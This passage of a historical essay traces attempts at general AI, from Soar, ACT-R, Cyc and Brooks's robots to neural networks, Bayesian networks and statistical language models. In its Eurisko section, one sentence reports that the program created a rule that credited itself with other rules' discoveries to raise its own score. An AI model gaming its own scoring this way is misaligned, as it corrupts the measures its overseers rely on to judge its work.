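The fall from 1,731 cycles to 7 is less impressive than it looks, because Soar was repeating an order it had just completed. A fairer test used 15 different orders and a version of Soar that already had 27 rules of advice. Switching on learning cut the number of decisions by an average of 14 per cent, mostly because of rules Soar had learned earlier in the same order. Rules from other orders had little effect, and some were too general and sent the search the wrong way. After two rounds of practice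 on the same 15 orders, the saving reached 84 per cent. In *Chunking in Soar*, Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985) had presented chunking as a general learning mechanism. It worked on every task they tried, but in this test most of what it learned was useful only for the order it came from.

How widely Soar's learned rules applied depended heavily on how people had described the task. If a programmer described the eight puzzle as a grid of numbers, Soar couldn't find the tiles next to the empty cell without looking at particular numbers and positions, so its rules included those details. A description that separated the tiles from their locations produced much more general rules. Ernst had faced the same difficulty when he prepared tasks for GPS. Soar couldn't yet choose a description for itself, and Laird and colleagues listed this among its major gaps, along with taking on new tasks unaided,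 deliberate planning and dealing with the outside world.

R1-Soar influenced its rival, XCON. By 1986 engineers at DEC were revising XCON with the help of the task structure that the Soar group had worked out, so general research had contributed an idea to a specialised product.

### TacAir-Soar

*Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* also lists real-time contact with the outside world among the abilities that general intelligence seemed to require. Soar's simulated military pilots were the best test of this ability. Jones, Laird and Nielsen (1998), in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation*, describe TacAir-Soar, which flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft in a 48-hour military training exercise in 1997 and completed more than 700 flights. The pilots used about 5,200 rules and had to fly in formation, talk to human controllers and change their plans when new orders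 arrived.

Soar's decision cycle had now worked for sliding-tile puzzles, computer orders and air combat. GPS had covered eleven small tasks, so Soar greatly extended the range and difficulty of tasks that one architecture could support. But people had written the rules for the TacAir-Soar pilots, and chunking was switched off. Neither the pilots nor R1-Soar, which configured computers, could do the other's task.

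*Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (2018) criticises both Soar and ACT-R because their programs usually carry knowledge for one task, and hardly any have had to manage a large store of knowledge covering many subjects. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes an architecture as the machinery that learns, stores and applies knowledge, and that stays the same whatever the task. On that view, a Soar program is narrow because it lacks knowledge, rather than because of a fault in the architecture.

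This defence is reasonable, but it makes success hard to measure. An ordinary programming language can also support flight simulators and puzzle solvers, and nobody calls it intelligent. Laird and colleagues had accepted in 1987 that Soar's ability to do a task was not very surprising once somebody had added the necessary knowledge. Soar's better claim to generality was that it could detect when it lacked knowledge, work out an answer and remember it. TacAir-Soar, its most impressive application, made little use of this ability.

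### ACT-R and human memory

ACT-R came closer to what Newell had asked of psychology. John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon, developed it from the 1970s onwards to reproduce how people think, including their delays and mistakes. It keeps facts in one memory and if-then rules in another, and attaches numbers to both. A fact's base-level activation, B, measures how easily it comes to mind:

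B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d))

Each t is the time since one past use of the fact, and d is the rate of decay, normally 0.5. Suppose someone used a fact 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds ago. The three uses contribute 0.316, 0.100 and 0.032, which add up to 0.448. The natural logarithm of that sum is about −0.80. The most recent use supplies about 70 per cent of the sum.

ACT-R uses two more formulas to turn activation into behaviour. The first gives the chance of recalling the fact. If the threshold for recall is −1 and the model has its usual amount of random noise, the chance is about 62 per cent at an activation of −0.80. After another 1,000 seconds without use, activation falls to about −2.48 and the chance to about 2 per cent. The second formula makes recall slower as activation falls.

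Anderson and colleagues (2004), in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, compared these formulas with the results of an experiment in which people practised recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" for ten days. People got faster with practice, and they were slower if the person or place also appeared in other sentences. ACT-R reproduced both effects, and its predictions correlated at 0.986 with the recognition times. Anderson and colleagues adjusted only two numbers to fit the data, and neither affects the correlation. They also applied the same theory of memory to learning lists, sorting things into categories and understanding sentences, which connected experiments in the way Newell had wanted.

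The formula may be useful for machines as well. Anderson and Lael Schooler's *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991) examined The New York Times, parents' speech and electronic mail. The more often and the more recently something had come up, the more likely it was to come up again, and human recall follows the same pattern. Forgetting is then partly a way of keeping the facts most likely to matter easy to retrieve, which any system with millions of facts needs to do.

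But a model that behaves like people is not necessarily a capable machine. In another experiment, people guessed which of two buttons would light up. One of them lit up 90 per cent of the time, so the best strategy was always to choose it. The ACT-R model learned to choose that button more and more often, as people did, but would have levelled off at about 86 per cent. This was a success for psychology, but it didn't help anyone who wanted better decisions.

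ACT-R also made some progress on learning new tasks from instructions, which was a gap in Soar. Anderson and colleagues gave it instructions for a simulated warship's radar station, written in a restricted format. At first it looked up each instruction as a fact. With practice, it combined pairs of rules into single rules that no longer needed the lookup. In a simpler task where the correct answer to the word "vanilla" is 7, for example, ACT-R first recalls the pair and then types 7, but eventually learns a rule for typing 7 without recalling the pair. It still couldn't read ordinary English instructions, and a person had written the rules for interpreting the restricted format.

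*Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026) calls ACT-R arguably the most successful cognitive architecture, but objects that it doesn't learn from the bottom up. Its rules come from explicit facts, whereas people learn to ride a bicycle without being able to explain how. The criticism goes a little too far, because ACT-R does adjust its preferences among rules by trial and error, as in the button experiment. But it can only choose among rules it already has or can build from others.

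Soar and ACT-R gradually became more alike. Soar began with rules alone, and its developers later added separate memories for general facts and past experiences. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) treats both as examples of a common model with a working memory, a memory for rules and a long-term memory for facts. This agreement is some evidence that researchers were learning more about how to organise a mind. The evidence is weaker because the two groups worked closely together, for years at the same university.

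### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat built programs that made discoveries, and this work led him to think the main obstacle was a shortage of knowledge. His program AM, finished at Stanford in 1976, began with 115 simple mathematical concepts, such as sets and lists, and about 250 rules of thumb. It kept a list of tasks ranked by how interesting they seemed and worked on the one at the top.

AM started without the idea of a number. It tested whether pairs of lists were equal and found that they almost never were. One of its rules of thumb was to loosen any test that rarely succeeded, and one of the looser versions was true whenever two lists had the same length. This led AM to counting, then to addition, multiplication and division. Another rule was to look at extreme cases, so it examined numbers with very few divisors and arrived at the primes. It even proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that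 every even number above two is the sum of two primes, but after that its discoveries became less and less interesting.

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could change its own rules of thumb as well as its concepts. In 1981 he used it to design a fleet for a national tournament of a space-battle game with a long and complicated rulebook. Eurisko's fleet of many small, heavily armoured ships won, and Eurisko won again the next year under revised rules. Lenat went through its results every day and gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit. Eurisko also produced a rule that put its own name on other rules' successful discoveries, which raised that rule's score although it had contributed nothing.

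In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown of Xerox explained much of AM's success in the paper *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. AM stored its concepts as short Lisp programs. In Lisp, a test for equal lists compares the first items and then applies the same test to the rest. Deleting the comparison of first items leaves a test for equal length. Small, almost blind changes like this could produce important ideas because Lisp's basic operations are closely related to mathematics. Later concepts had longer definitions, and small changes to those mostly produced nonsense.

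Lenat had unintentionally built much of the useful structure into AM when he chose how to represent its concepts. The result was still valuable because it showed that a program can discover a great deal by simple means if it has the right language for its subject, and it explained why the discoveries stopped. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna were more critical, pointing out in the same year that Lenat's published descriptions of AM didn't fully match the program, which made it hard to tell how much AM had done on its own.

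### Cyc

Lenat concluded that a program can learn easily only about things close to what it already knows, so it needs to start with a very large stock of ordinary knowledge. In 1984 he started Cyc at MCC, a research consortium that American companies had set up in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. His staff typed in facts that encyclopedias leave out, such as that dead people don't buy things and that an open glass of water should stay upright. Lenat and Feigenbaum hoped that by the mid-1990s Cyc would know enough to learn mostly by reading.

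Cyc's language, CycL, could express far more than MYCIN's rules. Lenat's team also divided the knowledge into "microtheories", contexts with their own assumptions. Cyc could hold that vampires exist in the microtheory for *Dracula* but not in the one for everyday life, without contradiction. Because all of Cyc's knowledge shared one vocabulary, it could in principle combine knowledge about medicine with knowledge about money or travel. The separate advisers built with EMYCIN were not linked in this way.

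After about twenty years and 900 person-years of work, Cyc had more than two million assertions about some 250,000 terms. Each assertion had taken an average of roughly 50 minutes of work, compared with four hours for each of SACON's early rules, although many of Cyc's assertions were very simple. In one application, Cyc used an average of 1,800 general assertions to answer a query. In another, Cycorp, the company Lenat had formed to continue the project, worked with the Cleveland Clinic on a system that answered medical researchers' questions. Lenat and his colleagues wrote that they had needed to expand Cyc's knowledge by only about 2 per cent for this system.

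These are the best figures from the period for reusing knowledge across subjects. However, they come from the project itself, and a count of the assertions used doesn't show that all of them were needed. A specialised program might have answered the same queries with far fewer.

Outsiders found large gaps in Cyc's knowledge. When the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited in 1994, Cyc found a picture of men with surfboards in response to a request for someone relaxing, but only because a person had described the picture to it in advance. Pratt's own questions showed that Cyc lacked the facts that the sky is blue and that most cars have four wheels. In 2003 Cycorp and two other teams encoded about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook and had their systems answer examination questions. Cycorp's system had by far the largest stock of general knowledge but scored lowest. The contest was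 a poor test of common sense, because everyday facts are little use for calculating how a solution will react, but it showed that Cyc's broad knowledge gave it no advantage in a new technical subject.

Cyc never learned to read well enough to take over from its human editors, and it couldn't hold an ordinary open-ended conversation. The combinatorial explosion had been a problem for resolution theorem provers with a hundred statements, and Cyc had millions. Its general logical search was so slow that engineers wrote more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules.

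Lenat died in August 2023. In an obituary, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had just written a paper with him on combining Cyc with language models, defended Cyc as an early effort that others should learn from and build on. Yuxi Liu's long history of the project, *Cyc: Obituary for the greatest monument to logical AGI* (2025), was much harsher. By Liu's count, Cyc had taken 2,000 person-years and $200 million to accumulate 30 million assertions. Liu judged that it had failed to reach intellectual maturity and probably never would.

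Liu is right about the method. Cyc had able staff and steady money for decades, so neglect doesn't explain its failure, which is strong evidence that people can't build general intelligence by typing in knowledge one statement at a time. Lenat's diagnosis has held up better. Later language models also needed an enormous amount of ordinary knowledge before they became broadly useful, though they learned it from text. Other research still uses some of Cyc's design. *Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2024) describes a newer architecture that stores its facts in CycL and arranges them in microtheories.

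### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks thought that Newell and Lenat had started with the wrong problem. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could see and move, and only a tiny fraction of that time to add language and logic. He inferred that perception and movement were the hard part, and that a robot could do both without a central store of symbols.

Brooks's robots had several layers of control running at once. The lowest steered away from obstacles, one above it made the robot wander, and another sent it towards distant places that looked worth exploring. Each layer connected sensors fairly directly to motors, and a higher layer could override the signals in a lower one. If the exploring layer broke, the robot still wandered without hitting anything. It would also go round a box that someone had shifted. The same change could ruin Shakey's work, because Shakey had needed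 a complete plan before it moved.

By 1990 Brooks's group at MIT had built a six-legged robot, Genghis, that climbed over rough ground, and another, Herbert, that collected drink cans from people's desks. In *Peer Review*, Brooks says that the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which has sold more than 30 million units, descends directly from his 1986 paper on layered control. He also counts as descendants the behaviour trees that control characters in most video games. That claim is more debatable, because game programmers developed behaviour trees largely for their own purposes, although the trees can express Brooks's layers.

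David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, made the main objection in a 1991 paper, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* He accepted that a robot can do a surprising amount by reacting to what is in front of it, but argued that a person needs concepts to plan next month's journey or compare two houses that are both out of sight. Brooks's answer was to start with simple behaviours, add more complex ones and see how far the method would go.

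In 1993 Brooks began Cog, a robot with a human-like head, arms and trunk. His group hoped it would develop human-like abilities by acting in the world and interacting with people. Cog learned to point at objects by watching where its own arm went. It also turned cranks, and in later experiments it poked at things to see which parts moved together. The work ended around 2003, and Cog never came close to a small child's range of abilities. Each new skill still needed its own design, and nobody found a way to get from reflexes to planning by adding layers. Brooks had made progress on acting in the physical world, a part of intelligence that Soar and Cyc largely ignored, but his robots were at least as narrow as the expert systems.

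### What language agents borrowed

From 2023, researchers began to build agents around language models, which are networks trained to predict text. These models have broad knowledge, but on their own they don't keep a lasting record of their experiences. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues drew on Soar to propose giving agents a working memory, separate long-term memories for facts, experiences and skills, and a decision cycle that proposes, evaluates and selects actions. They used the scheme to organise existing systems but didn't test whether it improved them.

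Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested a related design in *Generative Agents* (2023). They filled a simulated town with 25 characters, each controlled by a language model that drew on a written record of the character's experiences. The program chose which memories to retrieve by scoring each one for relevance, importance and how recently the character had used it, much as ACT-R raises the activation of recently used facts. A hundred people then ranked the characters' answers to interview questions by how believable they were. On the paper's rating scale, the full design scored 29.9, and a version without memory, planning and reflection scored 21.2. Together, these parts made the characters more believable, but the ranking didn't measure how well the characters could solve problems.

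Another test was less favourable to a separate memory. In 2025 Prateek Chhikara and colleagues published Mem0, which picks out facts from long conversations, stores them and retrieves the relevant ones later. It answered about 67 per cent of questions correctly, while the same language model got about 73 per cent when it reread the whole conversation every time. Mem0 was much faster and cheaper, so a separate memory is worth having when the record is too long to reread.

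The case for saving skills is stronger. Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023, plays the game Minecraft by having a language model write short programs. When a program works, Voyager stores it for later use, as Soar does with the solution to an impasse. When the researchers moved Voyager to a new world and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, it completed all of them, and needed fewer attempts with its stored skills than without them. R1-Soar's rules had transferred poorly from one order to the next. Voyager's programs were still useful in a new world partly because the language model could adapt them.

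Soar has benefited from the combination. In 2024 James Kirk, Robert Wray and Laird connected it to a language model and had it learn to tidy up simulated rooms. Soar queried the model about where each object should go, collected several answers, and rejected those that used words outside its vocabulary or mentioned things that weren't in the room. It completed between 77 and 94 per cent of the tasks without help, and all of them when a person could approve or reject its choices. Taking on new tasks had been one of Soar's major gaps in 1987. The language model now supplied the everyday knowledge that Lenat's staff had tried to type in, and Soar checked it against the room.

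## What learning, probability and faster computers added

The language model that supplied Soar's missing everyday knowledge in 2024 came from research on neural networks and the statistics of text, not from symbolic AI. Many of the researchers didn't call their work AI, and between 1970 and 2007 few of them were aiming at general intelligence. They wanted machines that could read postcodes, take dictation or translate, so a history of attempts at general intelligence leaves out most of their work.

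### What Minsky and Papert proved

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt used US military funding to build the Mark I Perceptron, a machine for recognising images. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, it had a 400-pixel camera, a layer of 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. Each output came from a threshold unit, which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and produces 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Rosenblatt's training rule changed the weights after each mistake. He proved that the rule would find correct weights whenever they existed.

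For some very simple tasks, none exist. One is "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The unit then has to satisfy four inequalities:

| Inputs | Correct output | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | *a* > *t* |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | *b* > *t* |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | *a* + *b* ≤ *t* |

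Adding the second and third inequalities gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. The first means *t* isn't negative, so 2*t* is at least as large as *t*, and therefore *a* + *b* > *t*. That contradicts the fourth, so no amount of training can help.

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert proved much more than this about machines in which many fixed detectors each examine part of a picture and a single threshold unit combines their outputs. To tell whether the number of black dots is odd or even, at least one detector has to examine every dot in the picture. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, the detectors have to cover more and more dots as the picture grows. Some properties of a picture therefore can't be found by weighing local evidence.

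These theorems don't apply to networks with more than one layer of adjustable weights. Two extra units are enough to compute exclusive or. One produces 1 if at least one input is 1, the other produces 1 only if both are, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. Researchers had known since the 1940s that networks of threshold units could compute any logical function, but they lacked a good way to train the units in the middle. Minsky and Papert guessed that adding layers would be unproductive, but they presented this as a judgement and called for research to settle it.

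The book probably hastened a decline in neural network research that had already begun, and mostly within American AI. Haigh found that AI textbooks had stopped discussing neural networks by the 1980s, and he holds Minsky partly responsible. But the group at SRI that built Shakey had already moved from neural networks to symbolic methods in the mid-1960s, before the book came out. Rosenblatt died in 1971, and nobody had solved the training problem. Research continued outside AI departments, often in engineering schools and under the name "pattern recognition". In Japan, for example, Kunihiko Fukushima published a many-layered network for recognising characters in 1980.

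### Backpropagation in one step

Backpropagation solved the training problem by working out how much each weight contributed to an error. Take a tiny network with one input, one middle unit and one output:

- The input is 1 and the first weight is 0, so the middle unit receives 0. It uses a smooth S-shaped curve instead of a sudden threshold, and turns 0 into 0.5.
- The second weight is 0.8, so the output is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.
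- The correct answer is 1, so the output is 0.6 too low.

The program now works backwards. The correction for the second weight is the shortfall times the signal that passed through that weight, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The correction for the first weight is the shortfall times the second weight, the slope of the curve at that point (0.25) and the input, 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.12. Adding these corrections makes the weights 0.12 and 1.1. The same input now gives an output of about 0.58, so the shortfall has dropped from 0.6 to 0.42. In practice, programmers make much smaller corrections and repeat them over thousands of examples.

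Backpropagation is fast because one backward pass gives the corrections for every weight. Without it, a program could change one weight at a time and rerun the network to measure the effect, but a network with 10,000 weights would need 10,000 runs for each small improvement.

Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed using it for networks like these in his 1974 thesis, but hardly anyone noticed. The method spread after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an article in Nature in 1986. Rumelhart was a psychologist, and Hinton had trained in psychology as well as AI. The twelve-year delay supports the view that the field neglected a promising approach, although a researcher who had read Werbos in 1974 would have had very slow computers and little data to test it with.

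### What the networks could do by 2007

In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon trained a network called ALVINN to steer a van. A later version took in a road image of 30 by 32 pixels, passed it through four or five middle units, and chose among 30 steering directions. After training on about five minutes of a person's driving, it could follow the same kind of road at motorway speed. Pomerleau could retrain it for a new kind of road instead of writing new rules.

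Neural networks sometimes get credit for work that other programs did. In 1995 the Carnegie Mellon van Navlab 5 crossed the United States and steered itself for all but 52 of 2,849 miles, while people worked the accelerator and brake. It used Pomerleau's program RALPH, which wasn't a neural network and estimated the curve of the road by comparing the camera image with several possible curves. Menzies mistakenly attributes the steering to ALVINN, Pomerleau's earlier neural network.

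Reading handwritten digits was the first big commercial success. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network on 7,291 digits from American envelopes. It misread 5 per cent of 2,007 new ones. The network applied the same small feature detectors all over the image, so what it learned about a stroke in one corner helped it recognise that stroke elsewhere. By 1998 a larger version, trained on 60,000 examples, misread just under 1 per cent of a different collection. Cheque-reading machines had used the Bell Labs technology since 1996. But a rival classification method, the support vector machine, did almost as well on the same digits and was easier to train. This is one reason many researchers lost interest in neural networks again around 2000.

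TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, learned backgammon mostly by playing against itself. Its network estimated the chance of winning from each position. If the estimate was 50 per cent before a move and 60 per cent after it, the program raised the earlier estimate slightly. Only the end of the game gave a definite result, which gradually affected the estimates for earlier positions.

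An early version received only the positions of the pieces, and after 300,000 games it roughly matched the best existing programs. Tesauro then added features that experts considered important. After 1.5 million games, the program lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. Strong players adopted some of its opening moves. Similar methods did much worse at chess and Go in the 1990s. Backgammon's dice probably helped, because they forced the program to try many different positions.

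Networks with many layers remained hard to train. The slope of the S-shaped curve is never more than 0.25, and backpropagation multiplies the correction by that slope once per layer. Over ten layers this shrinks the correction to about a millionth, unless large weights make up for it. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh avoided the problem by training one layer at a time. Each layer first learned the common patterns in the output of the layer below, without being told which digit each image showed. The researchers then adjusted the whole network together, and it got 1.25 per cent of the test digits wrong, compared with 1.4 per cent for a support vector machine that also had no built-in knowledge of images.

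That was a small improvement, and LeCun's network had already done better by using the layout of the image. The work mattered because it persuaded more people that deep networks were worth pursuing. Within a few years researchers had largely dropped layer-by-layer training, because more data, faster chips and a simpler activation function made it unnecessary.

By 2007, one training method had worked for steering and reading, and had helped to train a backgammon player. That is better evidence of transfer than any expert-system engine had provided, because nobody had to write down the knowledge for each new task. But the trained networks were as narrow as MYCIN. A network that could read digits couldn't play backgammon, and training it to play would have destroyed its ability to read.

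### Bayesian networks

Probability also entered AI through Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, developed in the 1980s after working on heuristic search. A Bayesian network is a diagram showing which facts directly influence which others, with a probability for each combination of influences.

Suppose a house alarm goes off whenever there is a burglary or an earthquake, and never otherwise. On any given day, the chance of a burglary is 1 in 1,000 and that of an earthquake is 2 in 1,000. If the alarm rings, the probability of a burglary rises to about one-third. If the radio then reports an earthquake, the probability falls back to 1 in 1,000, because the earthquake fully explains the alarm. In a system of rules like MYCIN's, the alarm would still have counted as evidence of a burglary after the earthquake report, unless somebody had written another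 rule for that case.

The diagram also greatly reduces how many probabilities are needed. Thirty yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations, each with its own probability, but if every fact depends directly on at most three others, 240 numbers are enough. This made it practical to use real probabilities in place of certainty factors. However, Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that the calculations can still become infeasible in large networks.

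Pearl's 1988 book had a quick effect. Haigh quotes Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, as saying that leading researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps took up probability within a few years. The method was general in the same way as GPS, because it worked for diseases, engine faults or junk mail once someone had drawn the diagram. It could also learn more than GPS could. By the mid-1990s programs could estimate the probabilities from data and sometimes work out the diagram too, though someone still had to decide which facts to include.

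### Speech and translation

Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM used probability without trying to model knowledge. A speech recogniser has to find the words that most likely produced a given sound. By a standard rule of probability, it can score each candidate by multiplying how common the words are in English by how likely they are to produce that sound. For example, "wreck a nice beach" might produce the sound with a probability of 0.3 and "recognise speech" with a probability of 0.2. If "recognise speech" is 50 times as common, it scores 0.2 × 50 = 10 against 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so the recogniser chooses it.

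In the 1970s most AI researchers thought that understanding language required knowledge of the world. Jelinek's speech recognition group at IBM instead needed recordings, text and computer time. Much of the text came from IBM's legal files, which held 100 million words transcribed for an antitrust case. By 1984 the group's system could reliably recognise a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. By the end of the 1990s an ordinary personal computer could take usable dictation.

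The group then applied the same reasoning to translation, using the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence, the program treated it as a garbled English sentence and looked for the most likely original. *Class-Based n-gram Models of Natural Language*, a 1992 IBM paper by Brown, deSouza and colleagues, describes this scheme for speech, translation and spelling correction. All three tasks need an estimate of how likely a string of English words is. A program that supplies this estimate is called a language model, and one trained on enough English could in principle serve all three, so the tasks could share a trained component as well as a method.

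### From counting words to predicting them

IBM's language model predicted each word from the two before it. It counted how often each three-word sequence occurred in 366 million words of text, and used shorter sequences when those counts were too low to be reliable.

Brown and colleagues scored IBM's model by "perplexity", which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. If a model gives the actual words of a two-word text probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, their geometric average is 1/8 and the perplexity is 8. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words each time. IBM's model had a perplexity of 244 on the Brown corpus, a varied collection of about a million words of English.

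Counting word sequences also leads to a combinatorial explosion. IBM's vocabulary of about 260,000 words allows almost 18 quadrillion possible three-word sequences. Only 75 million appeared in the training text, most of them just once. The group estimated that nearly 15 per cent of the three-word sequences in any new text would be absent from the training text.

A model that only counts also can't apply what it has learned about one word to a similar one. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) gives the example that seeing "The cat is walking in the bedroom" ought to make "A dog was running in a room" more likely, but the two sentences share only the word "in". The paper's network represented each word by a list of 30 to 100 numbers, which it adjusted by backpropagation as it learned to predict the next word. Words that appear in similar surroundings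 ended up with similar numbers, so a sentence about cats improved the predictions for sentences about dogs.

The network beat the best counting models, by a lot on a small collection of text and by a little on a larger one:

| Language model | Training text | Words used for each prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 1992 | 366 million words | 2 | perplexity 244 on the Brown corpus |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2003 | 800,000 words of the Brown corpus | 4 | 252 on another part of it (best counting model: 312) |
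| Bengio and colleagues, 2003 | 14 million words of news | 5 | 109 on other news (best counting model: 117) |
| Google, 2007 | up to 2 trillion words | 4 | scored by the quality of translations |

IBM's 244 and Bengio's 252 aren't comparable, because the two groups used different vocabularies and tested on different amounts of text. Both of Bengio's results also come from averaging the network's predictions with those of a simple counting model. The network's main drawback was the computation it required, with five passes through the news text taking three weeks on 40 processors.

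At Google, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) took the opposite approach in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*. They kept the counting but trained on up to two trillion words and punctuation marks, which gave them 300 billion sequences. If their model had no record of a five-word sequence, it looked up the last four words, then the last three, and so on, multiplying the result by 0.4 at each step. They called this method "Stupid Backoff". Its scores weren't true probabilities, so they judged it mainly by how closely a translation program using it matched human translations, as measured by an automatic overlap score. Translations were still improving with the largest amounts of training text they tried.

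This result went against an earlier forecast. *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling* (Rosenfeld, 2000) reported an informal IBM estimate that three-word models would stop improving after a few billion words. Google's models used longer sequences, so the estimate may have been right for three-word models, but Rosenfeld was too pessimistic about how much models that count word sequences could still gain from more text.

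Rosenfeld's other complaints were well founded. A model trained on one news agency's reports had twice the perplexity on another agency's reports from the same period. For modeling telephone conversations, two million words of transcripts were far more useful than 140 million words of broadcast news. This was poor transfer for systems trained on more text than any person could read. People also easily beat the models at predicting text, apparently by using common sense. The models treated language like any other string of symbols.

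In 2007 it was therefore reasonable to think that counting with ever more text was the more promising method. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) later compared the methods on the same 800 million words. Google's 2007 method had a perplexity of 87.9 (lower is better), the best counting model 67.6, and a neural network combined with some word-sequence features 51.3. The network kept its advantage on much more text, but training it took about 5,800 processor-hours, against 300 for the best counting model.

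### Moravec's hardware argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon, thought that slow computers explained most of AI's disappointing record. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that does the first processing of an image:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
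2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS.

Moravec put the machines that AI researchers used from 1960 to 1990 at about 1 MIPS. The brain therefore had about 100 million times their power. Computers improved enormously over those thirty years, but AI groups bought cheaper and cheaper ones. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) gives typical prices of $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 late in that decade. The power available to an AI program then started to double every year and reached several hundred MIPS by 1998. Moravec thought it was no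 coincidence that machines were suddenly reading text, recognising speech and driving across the country.

The estimate for the brain is very rough. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls a figure from the 1970s that was a hundred times lower. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who commented on the 1998 paper, started from the connections between groups of brain cells and got a figure a hundred times higher. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from a million to ten billion. Even by the lowest estimate, researchers before 1990 had far too little computing power to imitate a brain, but an artificial mind might not need as much computation as a brain.

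The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided the fields Moravec used as examples (chess, vision, speech and handwriting) because they thought these needed faster machines. They had instead chosen fields where they thought knowledge was lacking, and faster machines wouldn't necessarily help there. Hanson also asked why a few researchers hadn't simply been given supercomputers.

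Moravec replied that AI had never had enough money for powerful computers. Some groups did get a Connection Machine, which had thousands of small processors, but when Moravec tried one in 1992, he could get only about 40 MIPS of useful work from it, twice the power of his desktop workstation. Giving 1 per cent of AI laboratories the equipment of all the others would have put them only about seven years ahead. He conceded to Hanson that if computing power suddenly increased enormously, something else would start to hold researchers back.

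### Old methods on new machines

Moravec's argument can be tested by asking what the methods of the 1970s would have achieved on later computers.

| Method | Effect of a much faster machine | Would speed have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Search with ten choices at each step | eight more steps from 100 million times the speed | rarely |
| Chess by deep search | play at world-champion level by 1997 | largely, with better scoring of positions |
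| SHRDLU and MYCIN | quicker answers from the same knowledge | no |
| Single-layer perceptrons | quicker training, with the same four inequalities | no |
| Statistical speech recognition | dictation in real time instead of overnight | largely, with more recordings and text |
| Backpropagation, as Werbos proposed it | networks large enough to be useful | partly, with data and better designs |

Faster computers helped with problems that had been only just out of reach. In 1996 a theorem prover called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years. It took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. A 1-MIPS machine would have needed almost five years, so few laboratories would have let it finish. But most hard problems for general search were far more than eight steps out of reach.

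Something close to a direct experiment shows what faster computers added to neural networks. LeCun's digit network of 1989 took three days to train. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, with an error rate close to the original. When he added techniques invented since 1989, he more than halved the errors, using the same training digits. Faster computers alone produced the same network sooner. They also let researchers make thousands of attempts to find those better techniques, which they could hardly have made at three days each.

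Translation supports Moravec more directly. Franz Och, who worked on Google's 2007 language models, told Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011) that the statistical translation system he had at the University of Southern California, before Google hired him in 2004, took a few days to translate a single sentence. He expected Google's data centres to put the project several years ahead overnight. Google could also collect the translated texts that his method learned from.

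Training Bengio's network would have been infeasible in the 1970s. If each of its 40 processors did about 1,000 MIPS, its three weeks of training would have taken a 1-MIPS machine about 2,300 years. Suitable text would also have been hard to find, since few large collections existed in a form that computers could read.

Moravec was therefore right about methods that learn, but mostly wrong about those that depend on hand-written knowledge. Learning also weakens Hanson's distinction between a shortage of speed and a shortage of knowledge. A program that learns from text uses computing power to acquire knowledge, so once enough text was available, faster computers could help with both shortages. Faster computers could do little to speed up Cyc, because people had to type in its facts.

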